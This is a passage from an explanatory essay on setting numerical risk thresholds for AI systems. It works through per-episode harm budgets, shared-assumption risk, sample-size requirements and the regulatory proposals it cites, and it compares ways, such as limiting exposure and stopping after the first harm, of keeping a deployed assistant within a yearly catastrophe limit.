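Oddly, the Swiss limit for 1,000 deaths is a thousand times stricter than Russell's limit for the death of everyone. One reason may be that the Swiss limit applies to each of many installations, so the total risk allowed across the country is higher.

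For robots and vehicles, researchers have mostly borrowed numbers from elsewhere. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers prove that the remaining risk is below a threshold, then lower the threshold step by step. Its example thresholds are the aviation limit and a crash rate for self-driving cars of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half of survey respondents found acceptable. If this means crashes per person per year, it would allow about 170 crashes a year in a country of 340 million people.

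Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure probability before anyone tests the system. For an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians, they use aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. But cars operate for far more hours than airliners. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, which takes about 100 billion hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. If every car had such a brake and just met the limit, about 100 brakes would fail each year.

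Levy and Perl suggest estimating the failure rate from samples and adding a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. They don't calculate how many samples this would take for 10⁻⁹. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, even if none of them failed, because the inequality gives the same margin whether failures are rare or common. Counting trials without a failure, as in the rule of three, would require about 4.6 billion at the same confidence.

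The most detailed recent proposal limits expected damage. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks per year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the damage it does, then subtract the damage expected without AI. Their benchmark is $1 billion, the property damage that counts as a catastrophe under a California law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). They estimate that, to meet this benchmark, harmful access to a model that can carry out a complete network intrusion would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public release. This implies that public release would add about $67 billion a year in expected damage.

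Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. Their estimate depends on the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, which they take to be $500 billion but which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As losses rise across that range, the permitted share of access falls from about 7.5% to 0.75%. The law's $1 billion also refers to a single incident, while their figure is an average over a year. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

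AI companies have published few such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework refers only to "severe harm" without defining it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, because nobody can enforce them consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises on how to set thresholds but leaves setting them to others.

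Many companies instead consider *marginal risk*, the amount by which their system raises the risk above some baseline. This makes it hard to divide a budget among developers. Suppose each of five developers adds 10⁻⁴ to the yearly risk and counts the other four as part of the baseline. Each meets a marginal limit of 10⁻⁴, but together they add 5 × 10⁻⁴. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could all behave recklessly, partly because each expects its competitors to.

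### Are such numbers worth having?

The main objection, which Koessler and colleagues themselves raise, is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and experts are poor judges of rare events with very large effects. A limit such as 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ also looks far more precise than the assumptions behind it.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions without determining them. Companies would use the limits mainly to help set *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that trigger extra safeguards. One example is the ability to give useful instructions for a biological weapon. Testers can check an ability much more reliably than they can estimate a risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) is more optimistic about numerical risk estimates and proposes making them with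 Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of causes and effects in which each link has a probability that analysts can revise as evidence comes in.

A rough limit is enough to reject a system that misses it by a wide margin. An assistant certified at one harm per million episodes exceeds the limit of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ by a factor of six billion. If the regulator accepted a hundred times more risk and the assistant had a tenth as many episodes, the certified rate would still be six million times too high. The limit is much less useful for approving a system, because no feasible test could distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ from one of 10⁻¹³.

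Companies may also produce artificially low estimates to stay under a limit. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack so that none of them controls the total. Using separate assessors helps less if they all err in the same direction. With five stages, if each assessor gives half the true probability, the combined estimate would be 1/32 of the true value.

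Choosing an acceptable risk also means deciding how much a life is worth and how to weigh benefits against harms. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make these decisions, without stating them, whenever they release a model. Setting a limit in advance at least stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

Safety engineers usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would give an infinite risk. A regulator can avoid this problem by limiting the probability of such a catastrophe directly, as Russell does. That limit would then need a justification other than a cost-benefit calculation.

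### When a lower limit per episode stops helping

The worked budget considered only harm that adds up from one episode to the next. But the bound for every episode may rest on the same assumption, for example that real users behave like those in the tests. Let c be the probability that such a shared assumption is false, and let p limit the probability of harm in one episode when it is true. By the same argument as for the guardrail's limit of δ + T·C,

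total risk ≤ c + N·p.

Here c covers every assumption that the copies share. The limit is cautious, because a false assumption doesn't always lead to harm.

The table shows the limit on the yearly risk for the assistant's 620 billion episodes. The budget is 0.01%.

| Limit per episode, p | N·p | Total if c is 0.005% | Total if c is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.62% | 0.63% | 0.72% |
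| 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0062% | 0.011% | 0.106% |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00006% | 0.0051% | 0.100% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

With c at 0.1%, lowering p from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶ makes the total about seven times smaller, but lowering it by another factor of a hundred reduces the total by only 6%. Once N·p equals c, even a perfect p of zero would only halve the limit. The last column never comes within the budget. For a budget B, a designer therefore needs

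p ≤ (B − c)/N,

which has no solution if c is larger than B. A developer in that position should spend the next month of work on the shared assumptions and not on making each episode safer.

If half of the assistant's budget goes to c, the probability that its shared assumptions are false can be at most one in 20,000. By the rule of three, an assessor would need 60,000 comparable assessments with no errors to support that figure. Nobody has assessed anywhere near that many comparable AI systems. The formula is most useful for identifying which claims need better evidence, since a p of 10⁻¹⁶ doesn't help a developer who can't argue for a c below 1%.

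Some errors belong in p rather than c. He et al. add three errors to the failure rate measured in tests: the difference between the test scenarios and those in the real world, the statistical error of a finite sample, and the difference between how the system behaves in tests and in use. If an analyst can show an upper bound on the sum of these errors, that bound is part of p and counts once for every episode. For the assistant, the bound would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁶. The probability that the analyst is wrong and the sum exceeds the bound is part of c and counts only once.

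Assumptions that make p look very small often increase c. Levy and Perl's method estimates rare failures by assuming that certain scores in the network's output follow a normal distribution. This lets it calculate a tiny probability from a moderate number of samples, but the result isn't guaranteed to be accurate if the assumption is false. When researchers tested the method on language models with random typing errors added to the input, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution.

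### Five ways of meeting the budget

Developers can stay within a risk limit in several ways besides making every episode safer. The table shows five of them for the assistant, with the catastrophe limit set at 10⁻⁴ a year. The figures leave out c.

| Method | Result | Does it protect against irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce exposure to 1% | p can rise to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Yes |
| Apply the strict limit only to the one episode in a million that could cause a catastrophe | p can rise to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for those episodes | Yes, if developers can identify them |
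| Set separate budgets by severity | p can rise to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for minor harms but stays at 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for catastrophes | Only through the strictest budget |
| Stop all copies after the first detected harm | About 71 more harms for each hour of delay, if the true rate is one per million episodes | No, unless lesser harms give a warning |
| Renew the budget with each new version | Twelve versions a year bring the yearly risk to 0.12% | No |

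*Reducing exposure* is the simplest method, but the reduction would have to be enormous. With a certified limit of one in a million per episode, a budget of 10⁻⁴ allows only a hundred episodes a year worldwide. Reducing exposure doesn't lower c, which is the same for one copy as for a million. For misuse, the number of users matters less than who they are. The 1.5% that Anterola and colleagues calculated refers to access by people who would do harm, so a company that reliably kept out attackers might lose very few customers, whereas admitting a random 1.5% of users would lose nearly all of them. Anterola and colleagues stress that nobody has shown that any existing access rules achieve such a reduction. If the excluded users switch to another developer's equally dangerous model, the world's risk stays the same.

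*Strict limits for a few episodes* can be enough, because most conversations couldn't cause a catastrophe whatever the assistant said. If only one episode in a million could, because it involves dangerous biology or control of a power grid, there are about 620,000 such episodes a year, and each can have a 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ probability of causing a catastrophe. Levy and Perl similarly weight each driving condition by how often a car meets it. If glare gets a third of the budget of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and occurs in 1% of hours, the brake may fail at a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of glare.

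The hard part is recognising the dangerous episodes. Suppose a filter misses one in a thousand of them and, without the strict safeguards, each has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe. The filter then lets about 620 through each year, with a combined risk of 6 × 10⁻⁴, six times the whole budget. To keep the risk from missed episodes within half the budget, the filter could miss no more than about one in 12,500. Attackers would also try to make dangerous requests look ordinary, so removing the dangerous tools from ordinary episodes is safer than sorting requests by their wording. In a related proposal for robots by He and colleagues, engineers formally prove that one set of situations is safe and use statistics only for the rest.

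*Separate yearly limits for each level of severity* keep common, minor harms from determining how strict the whole system has to be. The first two yearly limits in the next table are average numbers of harms, chosen only as illustrations. The last column applies the rule of three at the assistant's present rate of use.

| Harm | Accepted per year | Limit per episode | Use without a harm needed to show it |
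|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a wrong payment that a bank can reverse | 1 million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | About 2 minutes |
| Serious injury to one person | 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 4 months |
| Catastrophe | 0.0001 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 30,000 years |

Developers can therefore measure whether they meet the first limit, and might check the second after release if they hear about every injury. They can support the third only by argument, because a good record on minor harms is weak evidence about catastrophes unless both have the same causes. Regulators also have to add the budgets together. If they allow 10⁻⁴ each for catastrophes from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the total is 3 × 10⁻⁴.

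*Stopping all copies after the first detected harm* limits how many more harms follow. Suppose that an update raises the probability of harm to one in a million per episode. The assistant would then cause about 620,000 harms a year, or 71 an hour. Let d be the share of harms that the developer notices, r the number of harms per hour, and τ the hours between noticing a harm and stopping every copy. If harms are independent, the average total is

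1/d + r·τ.

If the developer notices every harm and needs an hour to react, about 72 harms occur before a shutdown. If it notices only one harm in a hundred and needs a day, about 1,800 occur. A shutdown can't undo the first harm, so it comes too late for a catastrophe that happens without warning.

Lesser harms can still serve as a warning if the same fault causes many of them for each catastrophe. At a ratio of a thousand to one, there is only about a 0.1% chance that the catastrophe comes before the first lesser harm. But the fault would cause 71 lesser harms an hour, so the chance of a catastrophe before the system is stopped is about 7% if stopping it takes an hour and 82% if it takes a day. A developer who relies on warnings therefore has to stop the system within minutes. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small harms to improve risk estimates, and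 the same data would show whether a given kind of catastrophe comes with any warning.

*Renewing the budget with each version* doesn't really meet a yearly limit. If every version gets its own 10⁻⁴ and the developer releases one a month, the permitted risk is 0.12% a year and 1.2% over ten years. The developer could instead divide the yearly budget among the versions. The limit per episode then stays at 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶, because each version gets a twelfth of the budget but also handles only a twelfth of the episodes. The shared assumptions get no such relief. If each of V versions in a year brings new assumptions that may be false with probability c, the limit becomes

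total risk ≤ V·c + N·p.

If half of the yearly budget is set aside for shared assumptions and there are twelve versions a year, c can be at most about one in 240,000 for each version. Assumptions that carry over unchanged from one version to the next count only once.

Levy and Perl require developers to recertify a system against the same limit after every material update. This keeps the limit per use in force, but each new test is another opportunity for a version that exceeds the limit to pass by luck. If all twelve versions in a year were slightly over the limit and the tests had 99% confidence, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 12%.

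The methods that do protect against irreversible harm work better together. If one episode in a million could cause a catastrophe, and the developer restricts the necessary tools so that only 1% of those episodes still take place, about 6,200 remain each year. With half of the budget set aside for c, each remaining episode can have a probability of catastrophe of 8 × 10⁻⁹, close to the probabilities aircraft engineers work with. But the developer then has to assume that none of the other 620 billion episodes could cause a catastrophe. Every copy shares that assumption, so any doubt about it counts toward c and has to fit within the one in 20,000 set aside for c.
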